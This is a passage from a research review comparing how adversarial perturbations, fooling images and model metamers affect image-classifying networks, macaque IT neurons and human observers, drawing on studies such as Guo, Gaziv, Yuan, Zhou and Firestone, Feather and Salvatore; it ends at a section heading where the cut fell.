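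People were still harder to fool than the networks. The fairest comparison is with a second network of the same type, trained from different random starting weights, because the attacker can't use its gradients either. People typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as this second network did to make errors at the same rate. But the second network has the same architecture, training pictures and training method as the network used to make the perturbations. Some of the difference may therefore arise because the perturbations transfer less well to people, and making them with a network that resembled people more closely might reduce it.

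The strength of the adversarial training also mattered. The network trained at a budget of 1 was much less useful for finding changes that fool people, while the one trained at 10 worked but needed larger perturbations for the same effect. The team tried only three levels, so the best level could be anywhere between them.

Unlike the effect Elsayed and colleagues found, this one persists when people look for longer. The team varied the viewing time from 17 to 800 milliseconds, at a budget of 20 instead of 30, and the error rate stayed about the same from 100 milliseconds upward. At the shortest times it rose modestly or not at all. Eight hundred milliseconds is long enough for about four ordinary eye fixations and for feedback within the visual system to act. If slow processing protected people from perturbations in general, it should have begun to help by then.

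### Faces, and a stand-in fitted to neurons

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, used a standard network, ResNet-101, as their guide instead of a robustly trained one. They added a layer that predicted the responses of 22 face-selective neurons in one macaque's IT, then altered pictures of human faces until the predicted responses matched the neurons' average responses to monkey faces. They compared this method with several others, including simple blends, a network that translates pictures from one category to another (CycleGAN), and an attack on 14 standard networks at once, modelled on the one by Elsayed and colleagues.

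Yuan and colleagues altered greyscale pictures by a mean squared error of 200 to 800, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. On the colour scale that Gaziv and colleagues used, these correspond to L2 lengths of about 21 to 43. People saw each picture for at least a second, with no masking pattern afterwards, and judged whether it showed a human or a monkey. At the largest size of change, they classified human faces altered with the neuron model as monkeys 64% of the time. With the most effective untargeted distortion, they did so only 14% of the time, and changes made by attacking 14 standard networks were generally ineffective.

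The team also turned monkey faces into human ones (77% success) and noise into faces (94%). In both cases a form of simple blending worked best, so only the human-to-monkey change shows that the neuron model contributed anything beyond mixing two pictures. Noise is also an easier starting point, because it belongs to no category of its own and people readily see faces in random patterns.

To test the neurons, Yuan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell human from monkey faces using recordings from two macaques. The classifiers were about 98% accurate on clean faces. At the largest perturbation size, they classified 19% of the human faces altered with the neuron model as monkeys. CycleGAN's perturbations reached 21%, but they still reached 16% when turned upside down, which casts doubt on how specific their effect was. The neuron model's perturbations never exceeded 4% when turned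 upside down. The neuron model therefore had a specific effect on the recordings, though a much smaller one than on people's judgements.

It is surprising that the neuron model worked on people at all, because its core was one of the 14 networks whose joint attack failed. Both searches suppressed fine-grained noise in the same way, but the failed attack raised the score for the class "monkey", while the other imitated a whole pattern of neural responses. This suggests that a standard network's features hold some information about what people see, even if a search on its class scores misses it. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the failed attack had to work on 14 networks and the other on only one.

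Yuan and colleagues also estimated how large a change must be for half the attacks to succeed. For turning human faces into monkeys, the mean squared error was 750 for people and 2.1 for the standard networks. In the opposite direction, the figures were 550 and 4.3. Mean squared error grows with the square of the L2 length, so these differences of more than a hundredfold correspond to factors of about 19 and 11 in L2 length. The team thinks these figures overestimate the gap between people and networks, because attacks are much easier to optimise for a network than for a person.

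### Measuring the sensitivity of IT

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, attacked neurons in IT one recording site at a time, using much smaller perturbations. They recorded from 21 sites in a macaque, each of which picks up the combined activity of several neighbouring neurons. For each site $i$ they defined a normalised sensitivity:

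$$\tilde{s}_i(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\big|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the site's response to image $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its responses to many clean images. A sensitivity of 1 means the worst perturbation within the budget typically changes the response by as much as it normally varies from one clean image to another. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ puts neural responses, measured in spikes per second, on the same scale as network responses, which have arbitrary units.

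The maximum is the hard part, since it requires the worst perturbation for each site and image. The team approached it by repeating a cycle of attacking and refitting over six days:

1. Take a ResNet-50 trained against L2 perturbations of up to 2, and add 21 outputs with random weights, one for each recording site.
2. For each site, compute the perturbations that should raise and lower its firing most, and keep whichever has the larger predicted effect.
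3. Show the monkey the original and perturbed pictures in random order for 100 milliseconds each, and count the spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after each picture appears.
4. Retrain the whole network on the recordings, including the responses to the attacks.
5. Return to step 2 the next day with new photographs.

At a budget of 1, the perturbations from the sixth day moved the responses 2.7 times as far as those from the second day. An experiment that stopped after two days would have made the neurons look far more robust than they are. Even the sixth-day result is only a lower bound on their sensitivity, because the fitted model was still imperfect.

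The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units near the output of a standard ResNet-50, which fits the usual belief that biological vision is more robust. But they were slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units of two robustly trained networks. The team had searched much harder for the networks' weaknesses, using exact gradients and 100 random starting points for each attack, and had deliberately chosen an estimate that could only understate the neurons' sensitivity. A better search on the monkey would therefore widen the gap between the neurons and the robust networks. However, the comparison covers individual units and does not directly measure how well the whole system classifies.

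Guo and colleagues also took pictures from the category that each site responded to least and searched for changes that would increase its firing. On average, a budget of about 4 was enough to make a site respond as strongly as it did to the category it normally responded to most. At a budget of 10, the average response was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for that top category, though the changed pictures usually didn't look like members of it. Neuroscientists often describe neurons in IT by the kinds of object that excite them most, but a label such as "responds to faces" may be accurate for ordinary photographs and fail for pictures very close to them.

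Every site the team tested was vulnerable. In a closer study of three sites with 100 pictures, the team found an effective small perturbation for most pictures. Noise and blends of the same size changed the responses much less, which helps explain why decades of recordings had missed this sensitivity. The obvious weakness is that all the recordings came from one animal. A later study with three macaques, discussed below, found that the method works in other animals too, but it didn't repeat the comparison with artificial networks' sensitivity.

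### Hidden changes or visible objects

A change with an L2 length of 30 can still be easy to see, even though it is short compared with the distance between two photographs. The table puts the results on a common scale, for colour pictures of 224 × 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1. The face results were converted from greyscale.

| L2 length | What happens at about this length | Source |
|---|---|---|
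| 1 | People comparing an original and a perturbed picture are right 51% of the time (guessing gives 50%) | Guo and colleagues |
| 1.7 | A single pixel changes from black to white | Guo and colleagues |
| 2.2 | Half the attacks make standard networks classify a human face as a monkey | Yuan and colleagues |
| 4 | IT sites respond to their least favourite category as they do to their favourite | Guo and colleagues |
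| 10 | IT sites respond more strongly than to any natural category | Guo and colleagues |
| 30 | People choose the attacker's class 60% of the time out of nine | Gaziv and colleagues |
| 42 | Half the attacks make people classify a human face as a monkey | Yuan and colleagues |
| 132 | The median distance between two natural photographs | *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* |

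Guo and colleagues objected to the budgets in the earlier experiments by Yuan's and Elsayed's teams. Citing *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), they argued that above an L2 length of about 20, anyone can fool people without a model of vision by pasting the target object into the picture. Two members of Guo's team, Lee and DiCarlo, later worked with Gaziv on the experiments at a budget of 30, so the objection also applies to that study.

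If an attacker replaces a share $p$ of one photograph with the same region of another, the L2 length of the change is typically about $132\sqrt{p}$. A budget of 30 therefore allows the attacker to replace about 5% of the picture, or a patch of 51 × 51 pixels. That's enough to paste a small but recognisable frog into the corner of a photograph of a dog, and the frog could be larger if its colours were close to those of the background.

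Gaziv and colleagues acknowledge the result by Tramèr and colleagues as a special case in which small changes do affect people. Their main evidence that size alone can't explain their own result is that noise and blends of the same length didn't change people's answers. They didn't test pasted objects. It seems unlikely that a frog pasted over 5% of a picture would make 60% of answers "frog" when a dog fills the rest, particularly as the instructions asked for the category that best described the picture. But without that test, we don't know how much more effective the network's perturbations are than simply pasting in an object.

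With only nine buttons, people also couldn't answer "a dog with the skin of a frog" or "a dog that someone has edited". Some people who chose "frog" may have seen both animals and picked the more striking one. The perturbation often influenced people's choices more than the original object did, which almost never happens with perturbations from standard networks. But people may still have noticed the original object or the editing.

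Veerabadran and colleagues make a related complaint about Yuan and colleagues' pictures. They write that the changes weren't subtle and that a viewer could have made an educated guess about what other viewers would answer. Adversarial examples were interesting in the first place because the changes looked like harmless noise. The changes in Veerabadran and colleagues' own paired-image experiments come much closer to that, but the effect is far smaller.

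Part of this dispute is about the word "adversarial". *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) separates two kinds of failure by referring to an oracle, an ideal judge of what the picture shows. A perturbation-based example changes the network's answer but not the oracle's, and an invariance-based example does the reverse. If the oracle is a typical human viewer, an altered photograph that most people call a frog is a picture of a frog, so their answer is correct. Elsayed and colleagues instead assumed that the correct label is the one people gave the clean photograph, which makes the same answer an error.

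The measurements are the same under either definition. Small changes to natural photographs alter people's answers more easily than researchers had assumed from experiments with noise, and the changes that do so probably contain visible features of the new category. The perturbations that fool standard networks are more than ten times smaller, at least in the face experiments, and people usually see nothing of the target class in them. An explanation of adversarial examples therefore has to account for both the size and the content of the perturbations.

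Tramèr and colleagues made small perturbations that changed a picture's class according to human labellers but didn't change the answers of robustly trained networks. A search that follows such a network's gradients isn't steered toward changes the network ignores, even if they would strongly affect people. So the perturbations that Gaziv and colleagues found may not be the smallest ones that work on people.

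### Perturbations that help people

If robustly trained networks respond to the features people use, perturbations computed from them should be able to make an object easier to recognise as well as harder. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) tested this by altering each photograph to raise a robustly trained network's score for the correct class. People saw the pictures for 17 milliseconds and chose among 16 kinds of animal. Their accuracy rose from 75% on the originals to 84% on pictures altered with an L2 budget of 20, with the largest gains on difficult pictures. Three conventional ways of improving contrast and lighting had no significant effect, although they changed the pictures more.

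They then used the same method to teach people unfamiliar categories. Participants learned to tell apart four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or benign and precancerous colon tissue. During training, one group saw easier pictures first, with perturbations that strengthened the features of the correct class. The L2 budget started at 8, halved after each block of 16 trials and fell to zero for the last two blocks. A control group trained on random, unaltered pictures. Both groups then took the same test on new, unaltered pictures.

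| Task | Accuracy by guessing | Control group | Trained with L-WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moths | 25% | 47% | 60% |
| Skin lesions | 25% | 38% | 47% |

On the colon tissue task, the margin above guessing was 33% larger with L-WISE than without it. Training with the same number of trials was also 20% to 23% faster in all three tasks.

The method both perturbs pictures and selects easier ones, so Talbot and colleagues also tested each aid separately. Perturbations alone raised accuracy to 58% for moths and 45% for skin lesions, and the full method was not significantly better. When the team shuffled the altered pictures so that the strongest perturbations no longer came first, accuracy fell to 53% for moths and 39% for skin lesions. The skin-lesion figure is not reliably above the control group's.

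The test on unaltered pictures makes these results relevant to adversarial examples. A perturbation that exploited a quirk of human vision might lead people to the right answer while it was on the screen, but they would learn nothing about ordinary moths from it. What people learned carried over to new, unaltered photographs, so the perturbations must have emphasised, or at least drawn attention to, features that distinguish the species. In one moth, for example, they enlarged the characteristic spots on the wings.

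The altered pictures can also mislead people. When large changes were allowed, the pictures of benign moles all tended to look like smooth, uniform blobs, which hides how varied real moles are. The team warns that a network trained mainly on pale skin could teach people to expect melanoma to look the way it does on pale skin.

### Sensitive neurons and stable answers

A perturbation that people can barely see may push the response of a neuron in IT further than any ordinary photograph does, yet objects don't seem to people to change identity whenever a few pixels shift. Guo and colleagues offered two possible explanations. Human object recognition might not be robust, and a better search would reveal this. Alternatively, some mechanism that combines many neurons, in IT or in an area that receives its output, might correct the errors.

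The experiments with people partly support the first answer, since people's choices do change at a budget of 30. But at smaller budgets, people seem more stable than the neurons. Gaziv and colleagues estimated that people chose the target class more than 10% of the time only once the budget reached about 9. At a budget of 10, the monkey's sites were already firing faster than they did for the categories they normally responded to most strongly. The two results come from different species and different kinds of attack, so the comparison is rough.

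Pooling over many neurons is the simplest version of the second answer. IT has about 10 million neurons, according to *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a judgement depends on the average response of $n$ of these neurons, whose responses vary independently from picture to picture with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average then has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. An attack that changes a single neuron's response by $4\sigma$ changes the average by $4\sigma/n$, which is $4/\sqrt{n}$ of the average's standard deviation. With 1,000 neurons, that is only 0.13 standard deviations, too small for anyone to notice.

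But pooling protects a judgement much less well against an attack on the judgement itself. If a perturbation moved all 1,000 neurons by just $0.1\sigma$ in the same direction, the average would also move by $0.1\sigma$, or about 3.2 times its normal variation, because shifts in the same direction add up while random ones mostly cancel. Real neurons don't vary independently, so the numbers are only illustrative, but they show why one neuron can be very sensitive when the judgement isn't, and why this doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker who targets the judgement. The judgement's vulnerability depends on how many neurons a small perturbation can push in the same direction at once.

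The 2025 study made a start on that question by attacking several sites together. Working with three macaques and usually about ten recording sites at a time, the team chose a direction $\hat{u}$ in the space of the sites' responses, such as "raise site 3 and leave the others alone". They searched for a perturbation whose effect would lie along it. If $\Delta$ is the change in the responses, it splits into an intended part and a side effect:

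$$\Delta=(\Delta\cdot\hat{u})\,\hat{u}+\Delta_{\perp}$$

The team showed each monkey thousands of ordinary photographs, fitted a robustly trained network to the recordings overnight, and tested the perturbed pictures the next day. On average, the intended part of the change in the sites' responses was 2.7 standard deviations of their normal range. After an adjustment for the number of sites, this was 2.6 times as large as the side effect for individual pictures. The side effects varied in direction from picture to picture, so they partly cancelled over several pictures, and the ratio rose to 4.9. In a demonstration, the team used a series of perturbed photographs to write the letters "MIT" in the responses of six sites.

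These perturbations had to be tailored to each picture. The network predicted that adding one fixed pattern to every photograph would have no net effect in the intended direction. It also predicted larger and cleaner effects than the monkeys showed. Imperfect model fitting may explain part of that gap, because it alone made the method about five times less precise in a simulated monkey built from units of the same network. The brain may therefore be more controllable than the recordings suggest.

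Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues describe the changes as nearly imperceptible and suggest that the neural code is degenerate, meaning that many different states of IT correspond to about the same percept. The perturbations would then move IT between states that the rest of the brain treats as equivalent, leaving no error to correct. That would resolve the puzzle, but the evidence for it is thin. The team judged visibility by looking at the pictures, and their search limited side effects on the recorded sites but did not cap the size of the change in pixels. They also controlled about ten sites among millions of neurons. If the other neurons kept responding normally, simple pooling across neurons would keep the percept stable just as well.

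The units of robustly trained networks are slightly less sensitive than the monkey's IT sites, yet the networks reach the same error rate as people with a perturbation about half as large. If that difference isn't just a failure of transfer, and if human and monkey vision are similar enough to compare, people must gain some stability from the way the brain combines and reads out responses in IT, because the individual responses are no more stable than those of the networks' units. The face experiments support the comparison, since the pictures that fooled Yuan and colleagues' human participants tended to be those that shifted the monkeys' neurons.

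To separate degeneracy from pooling, an experimenter would have to measure perception and neural activity with the same perturbations. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues call tests of perception an important next step, along with larger populations of neurons. Guo and colleagues proposed applying their six-day loop to people's answers, refitting the network after each round of attacks. The 2023 experiments with people used fixed networks, so they don't show how much smaller the perturbations would become with refitting.

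## Images that networks recognise and people do not

Most of the experiments so far began with a photograph, but networks also give confident labels to images in which people recognise nothing. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced such images, which they call fooling images, for networks trained on ImageNet and on handwritten digits. One looks like television static, but the network labelled it a lion with near certainty.

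Two methods produced these images. Gradient ascent works like the attacks on photographs, except that it doesn't limit how much the image can change or need to start from a photograph. An evolutionary algorithm doesn't need gradients. It makes random changes to a population of images, keeps those with the highest score for some class, and repeats. If the algorithm changes pixel values individually (a direct encoding), the resulting images look like static. If it changes a compact formula that generates the whole picture (an indirect encoding), the images contain edges and repeated patterns. According to the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), images evolved on one network also fool others.

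The network mislabels the panda picture, which people can recognise, and it also labels the static, in which there is nothing to recognise. The second kind of error might help explain the first. If a network classifies a vast range of meaningless images as lions, some of those images may lie very close to any given photograph.

### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether fooling images mean nothing to people. They told participants that a machine had labelled each image and asked them to guess its label. The first experiment used 48 of the patterned images, each shown with the machine's label and a label taken at random from another image. People chose the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In the second experiment, the alternative was the machine's second-ranked label, such as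 "pretzel" instead of "bagel" for a round golden blob, and most people still tended to prefer the top-ranked label.

In later experiments, Zhou and Firestone offered participants all 48 labels at once, and in one of these they simply asked, "What is this?" Other experiments used images of static, altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and 3D objects with textures that fool networks from several angles. In every experiment, at least 81% of participants agreed with the machine more often than expected by chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a better guide to how machines misclassify images than researchers had assumed.

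In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected to this way of counting. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone who guesses at random gets one match on average. A participant who matched the machine on two images and disagreed on the other 46 therefore counted as agreeing with it, as did half of the people with exactly one match. By that standard, about 45% of people guessing at random would have agreed with the machine. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on half or more of the images.

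Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average share of images on which people matched the machine, which is much less impressive.

| Images | Labels or images to choose from | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | The machine's label and a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns | The machine's first and second choices | 91% | 62% | 50% |
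| Patterns | 48, guessing the machine's answer | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns | 48, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Static | 8 | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | 2 | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 3D objects | 2 | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The averages are still above chance, but in the experiments with 48 labels a small group of images accounts for much of the agreement. The "chainlink fence" image looks like a chainlink fence. Others share some feature with their label, such as the repeated rectangles in "computer keyboard". On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was no better than chance. For at least three-quarters of them, the label people chose most often wasn't the machine's.

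### How the choice of labels and images matters

If people were using colour and rough shape to rule out labels, their agreement with the network should depend on the alternatives. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the patterned images and four labels for each. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the three alternatives were random. That fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, when the alternatives shared the image's obvious features. For example, a fluorescent orange curve that the network labelled "volcano" was shown with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives. The network assigned its label more than 99% confidence with all thousand labels available.

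Agreement also depended on which image represented a class. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images for each class, and the Dujmović team asked one group of people to pick the most and least convincing. A second group then labelled those images, choosing between the network's label and three random ones. Their agreement with the network was well above chance for the most convincing images and significantly below chance for the least convincing, although the network was equally confident in both. If people and the network recognised penguins in the same way, they should have agreed to some extent on both penguin images.

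People did no better than chance overall with the static that fooled networks trained on digits, or with new static that the team made by gradient ascent on ImageNet networks. For the new static, participants had to choose which of three images belonged to a given class, and they identified none of the images significantly more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone, whose static came from an evolutionary algorithm, noticed that it often contained a small "object" near the centre when inspected closely, which may be why people did better with it.

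The last experiment used 20 images to which at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label. If networks agree because they pick up something that is really in the image, we might expect people to pick it up too. People chose the networks' label more often than chance with random alternatives, but less often than chance with competing alternatives.

The below-chance result is partly due to the experiment's design. The team chose the competing labels by first asking other people what the images looked like, so the wrong answers were ones that people already found plausible. The result therefore shows only that the networks' label isn't people's first choice. The test with random alternatives suggests that people still see some connection between the label and the image.

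Zhou and Firestone did not claim that people spontaneously recognise these images. They point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. A network's output can't represent that difference, because the network has to divide its probability among a fixed list of labels. On this reading, the two studies are largely compatible. People can see some of the features that drive the network's classification, but those features suggest many possible objects to them, whereas the network gives almost all its probability to one.

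Limited eyesight can't explain this difference, though it might explain why people don't notice the panda's perturbation. Dujmović and colleagues note that the same algorithm produced both images on which people agreed with the network and images on which they didn't. The patterns are plainly visible, so people must see many of the features the network relies on but give them little weight.

### Matching a network's internal response

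A fooling image only has to produce a particular final answer. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) set a stricter condition, which was to match activity inside the network. In human colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same because they produce the same response in the eye. A model metamer is an image or sound that differs physically from a natural one but produces almost the same activity at a chosen stage of a network.

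The team started with noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until the network's activity at the chosen stage matched its response to a photograph, for example of a dog. These networks pass signals only forward, so every later stage also responds in almost the same way, and the network classifies the metamer as a dog. If the network discards only information that people also discard when they recognise objects, people should call the metamer a dog too, even if they can tell it apart from the original photograph.

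People sorted metamers from ten vision networks into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They recognised metamers from the early stages, which closely resemble the original photographs. Their accuracy fell at later stages and was near chance at the last ones, where many metamers look like noise. Their answers to late-stage metamers had no reliable pattern, which suggests that different people made different mistakes.

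The team repeated the test with two networks that recognise spoken words. Participants heard a two-second clip and tried to identify the word in the middle from a list of 793. Recognition again fell sharply for metamers made from late stages, and these sound like noise. The team also tested several changes to how the networks learn.

| Type of network | How well people recognised its metamers |
|---|---|
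| Vision, trained without labels by comparing altered versions of each image | Approached chance at the final stages |
| Vision, trained on restyled images to reduce reliance on texture | No better than for standard networks |
| Vision, adversarially trained | Better, but late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs |
| Vision, trained with random perturbations | Worse than with adversarial training |
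| Hearing, adversarially trained on the sound wave | Generally better than for standard networks |
| Hearing, adversarially trained on a simulated inner-ear response | Better again, but still short of natural speech at late stages |

Robustness alone does not explain how recognisable a network's metamers are. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and the recognisability of final-stage metamers had a correlation of 0.73, but most of this came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Within a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, were about equally robust, but one had much more recognisable metamers than the other.

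An unrecognisable metamer is the opposite error to an adversarial example, because the network puts it in the same class as the original image and people don't. Training can therefore make a network more robust to adversarial examples, by extending the class to include more of the images people accept, without removing the metamers they reject.

Like people, other networks usually couldn't recognise metamers made from the late stages of a standard vision network. How well other networks recognised a set of metamers strongly predicted how well people did. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the mismatch between networks and people comes from quirks of individual networks. In this respect metamers differ from ordinary adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, so a theory that explains one may not explain the other.

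Individual people might have quirks of this kind too, but nobody can compute a metamer for a brain. The team argues that recognition doesn't require such quirks, since adversarial training and some changes in architecture reduce them in networks. Another limitation is that a search starting from noise may sample a network's metamers unevenly. They include the original photograph, for instance, which matches itself and is perfectly recognisable. When the team made the search favour smooth images, people recognised more of the results, though fewer than with adversarial training. Uneven sampling could therefore distort comparisons between networks, but it can't account for the existence of unrecognisable metamers, since a network that discarded only what people discard wouldn't have any.

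### Large changes that keep the label

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, turns the usual attack around. Instead of looking for a small change that alters the answer, the search looks for a large change that leaves it alone:

$$\|x'-x\|_2\ge\epsilon_l \quad\text{and}\quad f(x')=y$$

Here $f(x')$ is the network's answer for the changed image, $y$ is the correct label of the original, and $\epsilon_l$ is now the smallest change allowed. Each step of the search changes the image to lower the loss for the original label and, if the image is still too close to the original, moves it further away.

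On CIFAR-10, a standard network still labelled every attacked image correctly, with almost complete confidence, when the changes had an L2 length of up to about 16. Spread evenly, a change of length 16 moves each pixel value by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a pilot with five people, accuracy fell from 85% on the original pictures to 63% at length 5 and 8% at length 16, where they answered "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The figures for length 16 come from only 12 judgements, but the drop is too large to be explained by the small sample.

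People also recognised only 5% of pictures with random noise of the same length, so their failure on the attacked pictures isn't surprising. More unusually, the network keeps its original answer. A second network, which played no part in the attack, still classified 48.5% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with 14.5% of those with random noise. So on these small pictures the attack preserves or adds something that another network can use. On ImageNet photographs, by contrast, a second network kept the original label for about 10% of the attacked pictures, and for almost none after larger changes. Whatever the attacked network still recognises in those photographs seems to be specific to that network, as with many metamers.

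Borji describes the method as a targeted attack whose target is the network's own correct answer. The result is close to a fooling image that starts from a photograph. The search can add any pattern the network associates with "dog" while the rest of the change hides the actual dog.

Adversarial training didn't prevent this. A network with a robust accuracy of 45% still gave each attacked picture the same label as before the attack. Borji also reports almost no correlation between robust accuracy and resistance to the new attack, but that figure adds little because nearly every network failed completely and resistance therefore barely varied.

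### Measuring how much a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks are vulnerable to small perturbations because they accept so many meaningless images. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all images that the network confidently assigns to it:

$$\mathrm{PM}_c=\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>p_0\}$$

Here $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$ for image $x$, and the threshold $p_0$ is usually 0.9. If the manifold for "cat" fills nearly all of image space, every photograph of a dog is close to some image in that manifold.

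Nobody can list all the images in such a set, so the team sampled them by gradient ascent. Each search starts with an image whose pixel values are drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1. It then raises $\ln p(c\mid x)$ step by step, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1, until the network's confidence exceeds $p_0$.

To count the dimensions that the samples occupy, the team used the participation ratio. It depends on the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the samples' covariance matrix, which are the variances along $D$ perpendicular directions:

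$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_{j=1}^{D}\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{D}\lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally along $k$ directions and not at all along the others, the ratio is $k$. Directions with little variance count for less. For example, variances of 8, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 100/66, or about 1.5, even though the samples vary in three directions.

The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard network on CIFAR-10, and about 10 for natural photographs of one class. On ImageNet, the figures were more than 130,000 out of 150,528 and about 20. A second measure, based on each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for the photographs. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the team calls the mismatch between networks and people "exponential misalignment".

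CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, gave similar results. Its manifolds for phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters had participation ratios above 135,000, and the samples all looked like noise.

### From dimension to distance

Dimension alone doesn't determine how close a set is to a given point, so the team worked out the distance for a simple shape. They model the manifold as an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions and a random centre in the $D$-dimensional space of images. The average squared distance from a random image to this ellipsoid is approximately

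$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R_{\mathrm{eff}}\Big\}^2$$

The first term covers the $D-d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each contributes the full mean squared difference between two random pixel values, which is 1/6. The second term covers the other $d$ directions, where the image lies about $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre. It counts only the part of that distance beyond the ellipsoid's effective radius $R_{\mathrm{eff}}$, the root mean square of its half-axes.

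The team simulated ellipsoids with half-axes between 6 and 30. They chose these lengths so that an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions would have roughly the estimated volume of a standard network's manifold. The squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for those with all 3,072. For comparison, the average squared distance between two random images is 512.

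This model supports the general trend more than the actual size of adversarial perturbations. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 length of about 7, whereas an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows a length of at most 1.7. The formula itself gives a squared distance of only about 11 for these half-axes, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, but even that is a length of 3.3. (These comparisons with the budget and the formula are not in the paper.)

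The team tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy. Networks with higher robust accuracy had manifolds with fewer dimensions, and those manifolds lay further from random images. The squared distance ranged from almost zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional. Even the most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250.

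People could recognise only a few samples, all from the lowest-dimensional manifolds of the most robust networks. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, the recognisable samples were a horse, a dog and a deer, from manifolds with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network with a robust accuracy of 43% produced nothing recognisable, and its manifolds had participation ratios from 1,397 to 3,016.

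### The human side of the comparison

The comparison between 3,060 and 10 is uneven because the network's figure describes images it classifies as a cat, while the human figure describes only a collection of cat photographs. People would also recognise cats in drawings, in odd colours and in photographs with faint noise. Since noise can shift a picture slightly in any direction, the set of images that people call a cat has, strictly speaking, as many dimensions as there are pixel values, like the network's.

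This objection is less damaging to the participation ratio, which gives little weight to small variations. Adding random noise with an L2 length of 30, which barely affects people's recognition, to every photograph of an ImageNet class would raise the ratio from about 20 to only about 24, still far below 130,000. This is a rough calculation from the typical distance between photographs, and Salvatore and colleagues don't make it.

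The difference is real on this measure, but it is a difference in how far the sets extend. The set of images people accept extends in every direction, though only a short way in most of them. The claim that networks accept exponentially more images than people therefore depends on these distances, which the number of dimensions doesn't measure.

### What starting from noise does

The network's figure is also hard to interpret, because random noise already has a participation ratio close to the maximum. With $N$ samples of uniform noise, the expected value is about $D/(1+D/N)$. For the million samples the team used on CIFAR-10, that gives about 3,063, almost exactly the figure for the standard network. Very small changes to noise are enough for such a network to classify it confidently as a "cat", so the samples may be almost unchanged from the noise they started from.

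If the search started from photographs of dogs and trucks instead of noise, a standard network would again need only tiny changes to label them as cats, so the participation ratio of the results would be close to that of ordinary photographs. The same manifold would then appear to have at most a few dozen dimensions instead of 3,060. This is an inference from the method Salvatore and colleagues used, not a result they report. They did repeat the search from photographs to compare distances, which were slightly shorter than from noise, but their dimension figures come from the searches that started from noise.

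The high figure still shows that the network's "cat" class includes near-copies of almost any noise image, which people would never call cats. This is Nguyen and colleagues' finding on a much larger scale, but it is a weaker claim than saying that the class fills nearly all of image space. It also leaves open whether the noise images are related to the perturbations that fool networks on photographs.

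A classifier can be robust on a photograph even when its classes are as high-dimensional as possible. Suppose a classifier sorts CIFAR-10 images into "dark" and "bright" according to whether their average pixel value is below or above 0.5. Each class fills half of image space and has all 3,072 dimensions. Random noise has an average very close to 0.5, so a tiny change can move almost any noise image from one class to the other. Moving a photograph with an average of 0.4 into the "bright" class takes a much larger change, with an L2 norm of at least 5.5 and an L-infinity norm of at least 0.1, which is more than three times the usual budget of 8/255.

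The brightness example shows that high dimension is not enough to make a classifier vulnerable. But recognising cats is a different task from measuring brightness, and high dimension may well be associated with vulnerability in the networks that people train.

### What the correlation can show

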